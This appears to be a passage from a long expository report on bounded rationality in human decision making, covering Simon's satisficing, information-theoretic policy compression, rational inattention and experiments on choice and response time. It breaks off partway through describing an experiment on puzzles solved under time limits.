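# Bounded rationality in human decision making: do limits on information explain heuristics, habits and the trade-off between reward and effort?

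## What does it mean to say that a mind is limited by information?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people and other agents decide when their knowledge, time and mental capacity fall short of what a perfect decision would require. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, as shorthand for a proposal to replace the all-knowing agent of economic theory with something closer to an actual person. Researchers in several fields have since developed the idea in different ways. Some use information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. These researchers propose that a mind can let only a limited amount of information guide what it does, but uses that amount well, and that this single cause explains why people use rules of thumb, repeat old actions, and avoid hard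 thinking even when it would help.

### The ideal agent and Simon's objection

The agent of economic theory knows every option, foresees what may follow from each, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an option P whose outcomes x₁, x₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the formula is

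V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

If utility is simply money, a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20 is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing, so the agent prefers the first bet. The theory doesn't require people to do this arithmetic consciously. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if maximizing some expected utility V. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two options, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

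In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon examined what the classical theory of rational choice requires of a living creature. The creature must put a definite value on every possible outcome, which leaves no room for unforeseen consequences. It must be able to rank any outcome against any other, and know either what will happen or how likely each possibility is. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity.

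Simon used chess as one of his examples. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Instead of examining them all, he analyzed two positions by picking a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, exploring the opponent's replies, and dropping the move if one of them spoiled it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. A player who works this way looks for a good move without caring whether a better one exists.

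Simon soon named this satisficing, which means going through the options until one reaches a preset standard, the aspiration level, and taking it. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 will do and accept the first offer that reaches it. The standard rises when acceptable options turn up easily and falls when they don't, which is why a satisficer seldom ends up with nothing. Simon also worked out that an ideal seller would set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to what they could expect to get by holding out and pricing optimally from then on. But calculating that price takes nearly complete knowledge of the odds on all future offers, far more than the seller needs to apply it. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations".

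In a 1956 companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon argued that organisms get by with simple ways of choosing partly because features of their environments make those ways good enough. He illustrated this with a creature searching for food. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice* simulates a loose version of this example. In the simulation, how far the creature can see matters a good deal because food is rare.

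### Three limits that look alike

The 1955 paper also placed some of the constraints inside the agent. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, just as a river in its path does. Simon suggested treating limits on computation and prediction the same way, so that part of an organism's environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". The suggestion leaves open which inner limits matter, and the phrase "limited information" can mean at least three different things.

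A mind can be limited because it lacks facts. Someone selling a house doesn't know what next week's offers will be, and concentrating harder won't help. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, treat limited data as a constraint external to the agent, separate from limits on the agent's own capacity. They add that an agent with little data has to compress it to generalize to new cases, so even a mind with unlimited capacity could have reason to ignore detail.

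A mind can also be limited by computation. In the standard example, from the statistician Leonard Savage, a person must bet on a remote digit of pi. The definition of pi settles the answer, so the person lacks no facts. Savage pointed out that expected utility theory still requires the bettor to compute the digit, even if the work would cost more than the prize. Chess is also hard because of the computation it requires, since the rules contain all the facts a player needs.

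Another limit is how far known information can guide action. Suppose someone has learned which of twenty keys goes with each of twenty shapes and can recite the whole list. If the shapes then appear quickly, one after another, the person will still press wrong keys. They have nothing left to find out and almost nothing to calculate, but they can't make their action depend closely enough on the shape in front of them. The theories discussed here are mainly about this limit, and information theory provides a unit for measuring it.

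### Measuring how much the situation guides the action

A state, s, is the situation a person faces, and an action, a, is what the person does in it. A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The marginal action distribution, P(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s), is how often each action occurs across all states.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

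H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

If a screen shows one of four equally likely pictures, the entropy is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions always identify the picture. If the pictures appear with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because asking about the more likely pictures first lowers the average number of questions needed.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Applied to states and actions, it is

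I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the action when the state is unknown, and H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. The difference, called the policy complexity, measures how much the action depends on the state. Suppose each of the four equally likely pictures has its own correct key. Some possible policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Policy complexity | Correct presses |
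|---|---|---|
| The right key every time | 2 bits | 100% |
| The right key about 81% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three | 1 bit | 81% |
| One correct key for pictures 1 and 2, another for pictures 3 and 4 | 1 bit | 50% |
| A random key every time | 0 bits | 25% |
| The same key every time | 0 bits | 25% |

The policies in the bottom two rows, pressing keys at random and always pressing the same key, both have zero complexity because an observer who saw only the keys would learn nothing about the pictures. Policy complexity measures how much behaviour depends on the situation, so the variety in random pressing doesn't count towards it. The two 1-bit policies are equally complex but earn different scores. Someone who uses just two keys always gets half the pictures wrong, while the noisy presser keeps some sensitivity to all four and scores 81%, the highest score possible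 with 1 bit.

The same measure distinguishes this limit from the limit on computation. A bettor who always faces the same question about a digit of pi can answer correctly at 0 bits, because the answer never changes with the situation, but finding that digit may still take a lot of calculation.

Bhui and colleagues picture the whole path from stimulus to action as a communication channel. A stimulus produces an internal representation, which is imperfect, and the representation leads to an action. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information it can carry between input and output, over all the ways of distributing the inputs:

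C = max I(S;A), taken over P(s)

Psychologists who use these models often mean "capacity" in a simpler sense, as an upper limit on policy complexity. A person with a limit of 1 bit can't be right every time in the picture task, however well they know the keys.

The last quantity is the KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. It is the information needed to move from one probability distribution, q, to another, p:

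D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

It is zero when the starting and final probabilities are equal. For someone who begins with all four keys equally likely and ends up certain of one, it is 2 bits.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision as a change from a prior distribution over actions, the one the agent starts with, to a final one. They penalize the change in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. The penalty per unit of information is 1/β, so it is small when β is large. They derive the logarithm in the KL divergence from a few assumptions. The penalty must be the same whether a change is made in one stage or two, and it must be larger for a less probable change. Only a multiple of −log p, where p is the probability of the change, meets these conditions. They illustrate this with a single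 gas molecule in a box. Confining the molecule to a fraction p of the volume gives −log₂ p bits of information about its position, and the work required is proportional to the number of bits.

The two measures meet when the prior is the marginal action distribution. The KL divergence from that prior to the policy, averaged over states, is exactly the policy complexity:

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) D(π(·|s) ‖ P(·))

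For a given policy, the prior that makes the average smallest is the one that matches how often the agent takes each action overall.

### Using a limited amount well

A ceiling on bits doesn't say much about behaviour on its own. The table has two policies of 1 bit, one right 81% of the time and the other 50%, and a person with that capacity could also press keys at random. To get a prediction, theorists add that people make good use of what they have. This assumption is resource rationality. Falk Lieder (2020) defines it as reasoning and deciding by strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose it as a way of doing cognitive science: assume realistic limits, work out the best way to operate within them, and use the result as a hypothesis about the mind. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*,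 places the computational rationality of Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) in the same family. He writes the common idea as a subtraction:

overall value = performance on the task − cost of the resources used

In the information theories, the penalty is the policy complexity multiplied by a weight, 1/β, which leads to a formula for the best policy at a given weight.

Icard's main illustration is a mail-sorting machine that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian analysed in 1995. The machine reads handwritten zip codes with neural networks, some fast but rough and others slow but accurate, and it jams if the next parcel arrives before it has finished with the last. Under a fixed time limit, the best program runs the most accurate network that fits. If parcels come quickly and at unpredictable moments, it is better to run several fast networks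 in order of increasing quality. The best program will still misread some codes, but these errors don't make the machine defective, because no other program would do better on average with the same networks and conveyor.

Icard points out that people use "bounded rationality" in two senses. In one, it describes how far people fall short of the ideal, which is how the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky approached the biases they catalogued. In the other, which resource rationality adopts, the standard itself takes people's limits into account. A resource-rational person still makes mistakes, sometimes predictable ones, and an agent with more capacity would make fewer. But a person who was right 50% of the time on a 1-bit budget that allowed 81% would fall short even by this standard. The claim that people are resource-rational can therefore be shown to be false, at least where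 researchers can determine the budget independently.

It also requires more than satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Simon distrusted the step from good enough to best possible, and wrote in 1991 that bounded rationality "is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments". Icard replies that the optimum is a standard theorists use to assess a mind, and that nobody has to compute it in their head. That leaves open how a mind would come to be near the optimum.

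### What there is to explain

This report tests the idea on heuristics, habits and the trade-off between reward and effort. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, such as buying the brand one recognizes without reading the label. If using information takes effort, ignoring some of it can be worth the loss in accuracy.

People also act out of habit. A habit is an action that a situation triggers through repetition and that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted, as when a driver turns towards the office on a day off. The same driver can also plan a route to an unfamiliar town, choosing each road for where it leads. Psychologists call this goal-directed control. It is not obvious why one mind should have both, but habits at least reduce the information needed to act, since an action that follows a few familiar cues depends on less information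 than one that takes account of everything relevant that day.

People will accept a smaller reward to avoid a mentally demanding task, even when they can do it and it causes no pain. On the information account, a task is more demanding when the right action depends on more of the situation, and the reward people give up shows how much they want to avoid processing the extra information. But they might also avoid the task because they dislike the time it takes or would rather think about something else.

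## How can behaviour be derived from a limit on bits?

Doctors often prescribe a treatment that works reasonably well for most patients instead of working out the best one for each. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) use this example in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* to show the trade-off behind policy complexity. Tailoring the treatment to the patient gives better results, but the doctor has to take in more about each person and remember more complicated rules. For any limit on bits, a short derivation gives the form of the best compromise.

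### The problem and its solution

Let Q(s,a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s. A policy π then earns, on average,

V = Σ P(s) π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The problem is to make V as large as possible while the policy complexity, I(S;A), stays at or below a capacity C. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, credit this formulation to the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and his collaborators. It applies rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that works out how few bits a message needs if the receiver will put up with some errors.

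The usual method for such problems, due to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge. Instead of forbidding policies above C, one charges for every unit of information and adjusts the charge until the best policy uses exactly C. The quantity to maximize becomes

βV − I(S;A)

This amounts to reward minus information at a price of 1/β per unit, since dividing by β doesn't change which policy is best.

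Now raise one probability, π(a|s), by a tiny amount and lower another in the same state to compensate. Per unit of probability moved, and leaving out the frequency of the state, the raised action brings in βQ(s,a) and adds log[π(a|s)/P(a)] to the information bill. If the difference between the two were larger for one action than for another, shifting probability towards it would pay. So under the best policy the difference must be the same for every action the agent uses in that state. Calling this shared value log Z(s) and rearranging gives

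π(a|s) = P(a) · exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

The factor P(a) is the marginal action distribution, which favours actions the agent takes often across all states and doesn't depend on the current state. The factor exp(βQ(s,a)) favours actions with high reward in the current state, and each additional point of reward multiplies an action's odds by exp(β). Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is close to zero, exp(βQ(s,a)) is close to 1 for every action, so the agent does what it usually does. When β is very large, the agent almost always chooses the action with the highest reward in the current state.

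The exponential form comes from measuring information with natural logarithms, in nats. A bit is about 0.69 nats, so the penalty per bit is about 0.69/β.

The formula for the policy contains P(a), which is itself the average of the policy over states, so neither can be calculated before the other. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, solves this problem by iteration. It starts with a guess at P(a), computes the policy, averages the policy over states to get a new P(a), and repeats until the values stop changing noticeably. The starting guess has to give every action a probability above zero, because an action that starts at zero stays there.

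### Three pictures and two keys

Suppose a screen shows one of three pictures, each equally often. Key A is right for two of them and key B for the third. A right press earns one point and a wrong press earns nothing. Someone who always presses A earns 0.667 points per picture on average and uses 0 bits of information about the picture. Someone who always presses the right key earns 1 point per picture and uses 0.918 bits, the entropy of a variable that takes two values with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

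When exp(β) = 4, each bit counts as a loss of half a point. If the algorithm starts with the two keys equally likely, the first policy it computes is 80% right for every picture, and the overall frequency of A rises to 0.60. Recomputing the policy with that frequency raises it to 0.66, then 0.70, and it eventually settles at 7/9, or about 0.78. The table shows where it settles for this and other values of β.

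| exp(β) | Price of a bit (points) | Policy complexity (bits) | Average reward | Right key, A pictures | Right key, B picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 or more | 0 | 0.667 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.107 | 0.75 | 94% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.196 | 0.80 | 93% | 53% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.449 | 0.90 | 96% | 79% |
| no limit | 0 | 0.918 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

If each bit of information used subtracts half a point, the best policy scores a net 0.70 points. Ignoring the picture scores 0.67, and perfect play scores only 0.54 because it uses 0.918 bits, a deduction of 0.46 points.

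Once the penalty per bit is one point or more, the best policy is to ignore the picture and always press A. We can test whether an unused action is worth taking up. For someone who always presses A, we divide exp(βQ) for key B by exp(βQ) for key A and average this ratio over the pictures. If the average exceeds 1, B is worth using sometimes. At a penalty of one point per bit, exp(β) = 2, so the ratio is 1/2 for each of the two A pictures and 2 for the B picture. The average is exactly 1, so using B brings no gain.

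The table also shows that a person who begins to attend a little gets worse at the A pictures, dropping from 100% to 93%, while getting much better at the B picture. With so few bits they can't reserve key B for the picture that needs it, so some B presses land on the wrong pictures. Accuracy on the A pictures recovers only when the person uses more bits.

### The reward-complexity frontier

The reward-complexity frontier is a curve showing the highest average reward possible at each level of policy complexity. A policy below the curve wastes bits, since another policy would earn more with the same number. Researchers trace the curve by varying β and solving for the best policy each time, as Liu and Gershman (2025) explain in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*. In the three-picture task, complexity on the frontier is exactly 0.918 bits minus the entropy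 of a yes/no variable whose chance of "yes" equals the person's error rate.

The slope at each point on the frontier equals the penalty per bit, 1/β, that makes that point the best choice. The curve flattens as it rises, so information has diminishing returns. In the table, the first 0.196 bits add 0.133 points, and the remaining 0.722 bits add only 0.2 more.

Lai and Gershman point out that one can also fix an aspiration level and look for the simplest policy that reaches it, rather than fix the capacity and maximize reward. Someone content with 0.8 points per picture needs at least 0.196 bits, and the policy that achieves this with the fewest bits is the same one as before. Simon's satisficer and a person maximizing reward under a capacity limit can therefore behave identically.

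### What the formula implies about choices

At exp(β) = 4, people who follow this policy press A for 47% of the B pictures but press B for only 7% of the A pictures. The usual model of noisy choice, the softmax rule, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), without the factor P(a). At the same β, a softmax chooser gets 20% of the A pictures and 20% of the B pictures wrong. Both policies earn 0.8 points on average, but the softmax policy uses 0.249 bits, compared with 0.196 for the first.

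Liu and Gershman note that the two rules agree when the best policy uses all actions equally often, so a task in which every action is right equally often can't distinguish them. The rules differ most clearly at low β, where softmax choice approaches pressing keys at random and the compressed policy approaches always taking the usual action.

Lai and Gershman use a version of this task with a third key that is never right. A softmax chooser presses this key as often as the other wrong one. A chooser following the compressed policy never presses it, because the formula multiplies by each key's overall frequency, and this key's frequency falls to zero. Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options that are still chosen, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) derives such sets from the same formula. An option can drop out even if it would sometimes be the best one,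 as key B does when the penalty per bit exceeds one point.

The policy also looks random from outside, even though the derivation adds no noise. With two keys, no fixed rule between always pressing A and perfect play does better than always pressing A, so the best use of a middling budget is to let the picture influence the choice of key without determining it. Alternating between the two extremes earns less. Someone who played perfectly on about a fifth of the trials, chosen by a private coin, and pressed A on the rest would use 0.196 bits on average and earn 0.74 points, against 0.80 for the best policy.

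Once the agent has reached this policy, it has no reason to prefer the right key to the wrong one. For the B picture, a right press uses log₂(0.533/0.222), or 1.26 bits, of information. Subtracting 0.63 points for those bits leaves 0.37 of the point earned. A wrong press of A earns nothing, but A is less likely for this picture than it is overall, so the logarithm is negative and the press gains 0.37 points. The two presses therefore have equal value, as the derivation required. Only the average over all presses is a real quantity of information, but the values for single presses show why the errors would persist however long someone practised the task.

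### Getting there without solving equations

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the complete table of rewards and a sum over every state, which Lai and Gershman consider unworkable when there are many states, and nobody supposes that people run it. They propose a rule that a learner can apply after each trial. The learner weights the reward by β, subtracts the information cost of the chosen action, log[π(a|s)/P(a)], and compares the result with a running average for the same state. A result above the average strengthens the tendency to take that action in that state, and a result below it weakens the tendency. An unusual action therefore has to bring a larger reward than a usual one to be strengthened by the same amount.

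Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe another mechanism, in which the agent draws options at random from a prior distribution and takes the first one that passes a test, which better options are more likely to pass. For the three pictures, suppose that key A comes to mind 7/9 of the time and key B 2/9. The right key always passes, the wrong one passes one time in four, and rejected keys can come to mind again. The person will then be right for 93% of the A pictures and 53% of the B pictures, exactly as in the table, without ever comparing the two keys.

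The procedure resembles satisficing, and it scales well. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the number of options an agent inspects depends on how demanding the test is, and hardly at all on how many there are. But the procedure takes the prior as given, so an agent whose options come to mind with the wrong frequencies will do worse than the frontier allows.

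### Why unusual responses should take longer

The formula gives probabilities but not times, so predicting how quickly people respond requires an added assumption about how long it takes to use information. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* makes this explicit when it extends such a model to object naming. The simplest assumption is that the time is proportional to the amount of processing.

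Liu and colleagues use a coding argument to link policy complexity to response time. They assume the mind stores each state as a string of bits, using an efficient scheme such as a Huffman code, which gives short strings to common states and long strings to rare ones. If the mind reads these strings at a constant speed, average response time should rise linearly with policy complexity, starting from the time it takes to move a finger.

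Lai and Gershman predict the response time on a single trial as the sum of a fixed delay, a term that grows with log[π(a|s)/P(a)], and a term for the entropy of the policy in that state. At exp(β) = 4, the log ratio for a correct press is 0.26 bits for an A picture and 1.26 bits for the B picture, and the entropies are 0.35 and 1.00 bits. Both terms make a correct press of B slower than a correct press of A, even if the person has seen the three pictures equally often and knows all the answers. Wrongly pressing A for the B picture should be quicker than correctly pressing B. They included the entropy term because people speed up with practice even where their policies get more complex, which the log ratio alone can't produce.

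If processing information takes time, a person paid by results also has a reason to use less of it that is unrelated to mental limits. Liu and colleagues calculate reward per second by dividing average reward by the response time plus the pause before the next trial. Suppose a press takes half a second, plus half a second for every bit. With no pause between pictures, always pressing A earns 1.33 points a second and perfect play earns 1.04. With a two-second pause, perfect play earns more, 0.34 points a second against 0.27. So low policy complexity alone doesn't show that thinking is unpleasant or that capacity is small.

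### Rational inattention

Economists arrived at the same formula from a different problem. In 2003 the American economist Christopher Sims published a model of people who cannot absorb all the information available to them and choose what to attend to. He too measured information by mutual information, and his model grew into the theory of rational inattention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, stress that, unlike older models of ignorance, the theory lets people choose the kind of information as well as the amount. For example, a manager can learn a lot about slumps in demand and little about booms if mistakes in a slump cost more.

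Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied this to choices between separate options, such as a firm deciding which applicant to hire. The firm starts with uncertain beliefs about how good each applicant is. It can learn more by any method it likes, at a cost of λ for each unit of uncertainty it removes, much like a fee per yes-or-no question. It then hires the applicant who looks best.

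On the face of it the firm has to solve two problems, what to ask and whom to hire. Matějka and McKay showed that they collapse into one. If two different findings would lead to hiring the same person, the firm has paid for a distinction it doesn't use. An optimal investigation therefore has exactly one finding for each possible choice, and its cost is λ times the mutual information between the applicants' true quality and the choice. The solution is

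P(i|v) = P(i) · exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ P(j) · exp(vⱼ/λ)

where v lists the true payoffs and P(i) is how likely the firm is to choose option i before it learns anything. Writing Q for v and β for 1/λ turns this into the formula for policy compression.

The result mattered to economists because it explained a formula they already used. When the options look the same in advance, the P(i) are equal and cancel, leaving the multinomial logit model, perhaps the most widely used model of choices between separate options. Economists had usually justified logit by assuming that people judge each option's value with random error from the extreme value distribution, but nobody had a clear reason to expect that distribution.

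Deriving the rule from a limit on information also avoids a well-known problem with the logit model. Suppose a commuter finds a bus and a train equally good and takes each half the time. If a second bus is added that differs only in colour, the logit model gives each of the three vehicles a third of the trips, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows the buses are equivalent treats them as one option, and the train keeps its half. Matějka and McKay also found that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, because it changes what is worth investigating. This cannot happen in models where people simply add noise to fixed values.

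The two theories put the limit in different places. In rational inattention, the person doesn't know the state and must use attention to learn it. In the three-picture task, the person can see the picture but has trouble making the key they press depend on it. The mathematics is the same, so choice data that fit the formula can't show which of these is happening. The penalty per unit of information may also vary with the situation. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), an economic application, allows a lower penalty when information is clearly organized and easy to interpret.

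### Starting from a fixed distribution

With Ortega and Braun's charge for departing from a prior distribution, p₀, the agent maximizes

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

where U(x) is the gain from option x. Physicists will recognize a free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. The solution is p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z, the same as before except that p₀ replaces the marginal action distribution. It needs no iteration, because p₀ is known from the start.

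The quantity (1/β) log Z is the value of the whole decision to the agent after subtracting the penalty for using information, so the agent should be indifferent between facing the decision and receiving that amount for certain. As β grows, this value approaches that of the best option, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the average under p₀. Ortega and Braun also allow negative β, which concentrates the probability on the worst outcome, to describe a pessimist's expectations about the world.

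If a fixed prior doesn't match how often the agent ends up taking each action, the agent loses points for extra bits. Suppose someone in the three-picture task starts each trial with an even prior over the keys and loses half a point per bit. The best response is the softmax policy, which is 80% right for every picture. Its average KL divergence from the prior is 0.278 bits. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, show that this average is always the sum of the policy complexity, here 0.249 bits, and the divergence between the agent's overall action frequencies and its prior, here 0.029 bits.

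They also describe how an agent could remove the second part by treating the prior as a habit and updating it with a running count of its own actions. In a stable environment the prior and the frequencies converge, which carries out the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm one action at a time. The first few steps are those given above, where the frequency of key A rises from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.66.

Keeping the prior fixed makes planning easier to compute. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) builds on work by the control theorist Emanuel Todorov, in which a system has a default behaviour and the controller is penalised for changing it. A rocket, for example, falls unless it burns fuel. In a maze, the value of turning left now depends on the best turn at the next junction, which depends on the best turn at the one after that. Taking the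 maximum at each junction makes the equations nonlinear and hard to solve. Penalising KL divergence from a default policy replaces each maximum with a smooth average, so solving a single linear equation gives the values at all the junctions.

Piray and Daw tested this method on random decision trees seven choices deep. With a default that treated all branches alike, it found paths almost as good as the best ones. The default doesn't have to change when the goal does, so an agent can store and reuse the results of much of the computation, but its choices always lean somewhat towards the default. Some explanations of why people both plan and act from habit start from this trade-off.

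### A cap or a price

The derivation began with a cap on bits and ended with a price per bit. For a single task at a single rate of pay, a person who can't use more than 0.196 bits follows the same policy as one who will pay half a point per bit. Researchers therefore describe β both ways. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, a study of planning under uncertainty, a larger β means a larger information budget, while in economics 1/β is a price. Matějka and McKay note that their formula holds either way, since only the cost of the last unit of information affects the choice.

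The two readings predict different behaviour when the task or the reward changes. If the reward for a correct press doubles to two points, someone with a cap of 0.196 bits stays at 80% correct. Someone who loses half a point for each bit used rises to 94% correct and uses 0.60 bits. For this second person, multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect as dividing the loss per bit by that number.

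Changing the task has a similar effect. In the task with four pictures and four keys, the person with the cap would still use 0.196 bits and would be right about 49% of the time. The person who loses half a point per bit would use 0.34 bits and be right 57% of the time. Liu and colleagues observe that some studies of policy compression assume a fixed capacity and others a constant penalty per bit, with little evidence that people are sensitive to either.

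Between a constant price and a cap lies a price that rises with the amount of information used. Sims's 2003 model used a cap, which is the extreme case of a rising price because information is free up to the limit and unobtainable beyond it. Maćkowiak and colleagues use a constant price for simplicity, but regard a rising one as reasonable in many settings. A person facing a rising price would respond to doubled pay, but by less than someone facing a constant one.

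## Do people's choices follow the formula?

If people follow the formula, their wrong presses should favour the keys they press most often overall, even when another wrong key would bring the same reward. Lai and Gershman designed an experiment to test this prediction, whereas earlier work on policy compression had reanalysed data collected for other purposes.

### Three pictures and three keys

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. A picture appeared, the person had two seconds to press a key, and a green or red border showed whether the press had earned a point. More points meant a larger bonus. The researchers told participants that several pictures might share a right key and that a picture might have more than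 one right key.

Every participant did three tasks, each with a control condition and a changed one. In the first task, the changed condition showed one picture three times as often as each of the others. Every picture had one best key and two worse keys that paid equally often, so the payoffs gave no reason to prefer one worse key to the other. In the second task, each picture had its own key in the control condition. In the changed condition, one key always paid, whatever the picture, and two of the pictures also had a second key that always paid. In the third task, two pictures shared a key in both conditions, and the changed condition cut the time limit from two seconds to one.

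The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Change | Policy complexity | Average reward | Pull towards the frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture appears more often | no reliable change | up, 0.34 | 0.25 and 0.15 for the two rare pictures |
| One key works for every picture | down, 0.20 | up, 0.89 | 0.31 and 0.34 for the two pictures with a choice |
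| Half the time to respond | down, 0.50 | down, 0.49 | 0.32 for the picture with its own key |

In the first task, people who got a rare picture wrong tended to press the key for the common picture, but they showed no such preference in the control condition. The effect is small. The rise in reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because people saw the common picture 90 times, which gave them more practice with it.

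The third task gives the clearest result. Under time pressure, people pressed the shared key more often for the picture it didn't suit, but they pressed the second-best key for the other two pictures no more often than before. Someone who simply became more careless would have made more of both errors.

The formula makes a stronger prediction for the second task, and people's choices did not match it. Anyone who always pressed the shared key would have earned every point while using 0 bits, so if using information carries any penalty, the best policy ignores the pictures. People did prefer the shared key to the other key that always earned points, but their policy complexity fell only slightly, and the pictures still influenced their choices. They may never have noticed that one key was enough. Lai and Gershman also mention evidence that people sometimes seek out complex policies for their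 own sake, for instance in games without an explicit reward.

People who used fewer bits favoured the frequent key more strongly, with a correlation of −0.82 in the second task but only −0.18 in the first. Part of this correlation arises because both measures are calculated from the same key presses, but it isn't guaranteed, since someone who pressed keys at random would use few bits without favouring any key. Among people with simple policies, those who favoured the shared key most also gained the most from having a shared key.

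### Why the kind of error matters

Lai and Gershman compared their model with two others. The first, standard reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of the reward each key gives for each picture and chooses by the softmax rule. The second adds a working memory to this slow learner. The memory records the latest outcome perfectly, but it forgets, and it contributes less when there are more pictures than it can hold. Both models can match people's accuracy and, with suitable settings, their policy complexity, but they make different errors from people. Each model treats every picture separately, so it presses two equally rewarded keys equally often for a picture, however often people use those keys for other pictures.

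Both rival models also wrongly predicted that people with more complex policies would respond faster. Those people responded more slowly in every condition, with correlations between policy complexity and response time of 0.51 to 0.67.

The compression models fitted the data better overall than their rivals. But Lai and Gershman fitted choices and response times together and used a different account of response time for the rivals, so the fit scores don't isolate the effect of the factor P(a). They also couldn't reliably tell whether the right compression model has a fixed β, adjusts β to meet a cap on bits, or adjusts it to reach a desired reward. A model combining the cap and the desired reward came closest to reproducing how people learned.

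A general tendency to repeat keys regardless of the picture could explain the errors more simply, but neither rival model included one. A softmax learner with this tendency would also drift towards frequent keys, without any limit on information. Lai and Gershman accept that other kinds of repetition, such as motor habits, may occur alongside compression.

Lai and Gershman found some sign of a stable budget. Average complexity was about the same in the three control conditions, and people who used more bits in one task tended to use more in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. This consistency could reflect each person's capacity or the effort each chose to make. Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an experiment in which 40 people learned picture sets of different sizes. The bias towards frequent keys appeared at every set size and grew slightly, though not steadily, with the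 number of pictures.

### More keys and less time

Liu and Gershman gave participants a safe option that let them ignore the picture. On each trial, people saw one of six pictures and chose among seven keys. Each of the six number keys earned 1 point for its matching picture and lost 0.18 points for any other. The seventh key earned 0.2 points whatever the picture. Missing the deadline lost them a point. Participants were shown the correct pairs beforehand, and each played with deadlines of 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds. Liu and Gershman analysed data from 75 people, after excluding 26 who had missed 20 or more deadlines.

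At 0 bits, the best policy is to press the safe key every time. With less time, people moved toward this policy. They used fewer bits, earned less, pressed fewer different keys and relied more on the safe one. The softmax rule can't easily produce this shift. Whatever the value of β, a softmax chooser who knew the payoffs would press the safe key on at most about 15% of trials. In Liu and Gershman's regression, the estimated effect of the deadline on that share was 31 percentage points, about twice that maximum.

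Most people earned close to the best possible reward for the bits they used. The number of keys they used explains some of the shortfall, since someone who considers only four keys can't be right for all six pictures. But 13 of the 75 people used nearly all the keys with little regard to the picture, and earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. Liu and Gershman suspect that these people had only a vague idea of the reward for each key. In simulations, adding random errors to an agent's beliefs about the rewards produced similar losses, and considering more keys sometimes made the losses worse. Policy compression assumes that people know the rewards, so it can't describe this kind of failure.

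Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave thirty people puzzles to solve. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the person had to set three central circles to black or white so that every patch matched in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. People trained on four puzzles with ten seconds for each attempt, then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing which.

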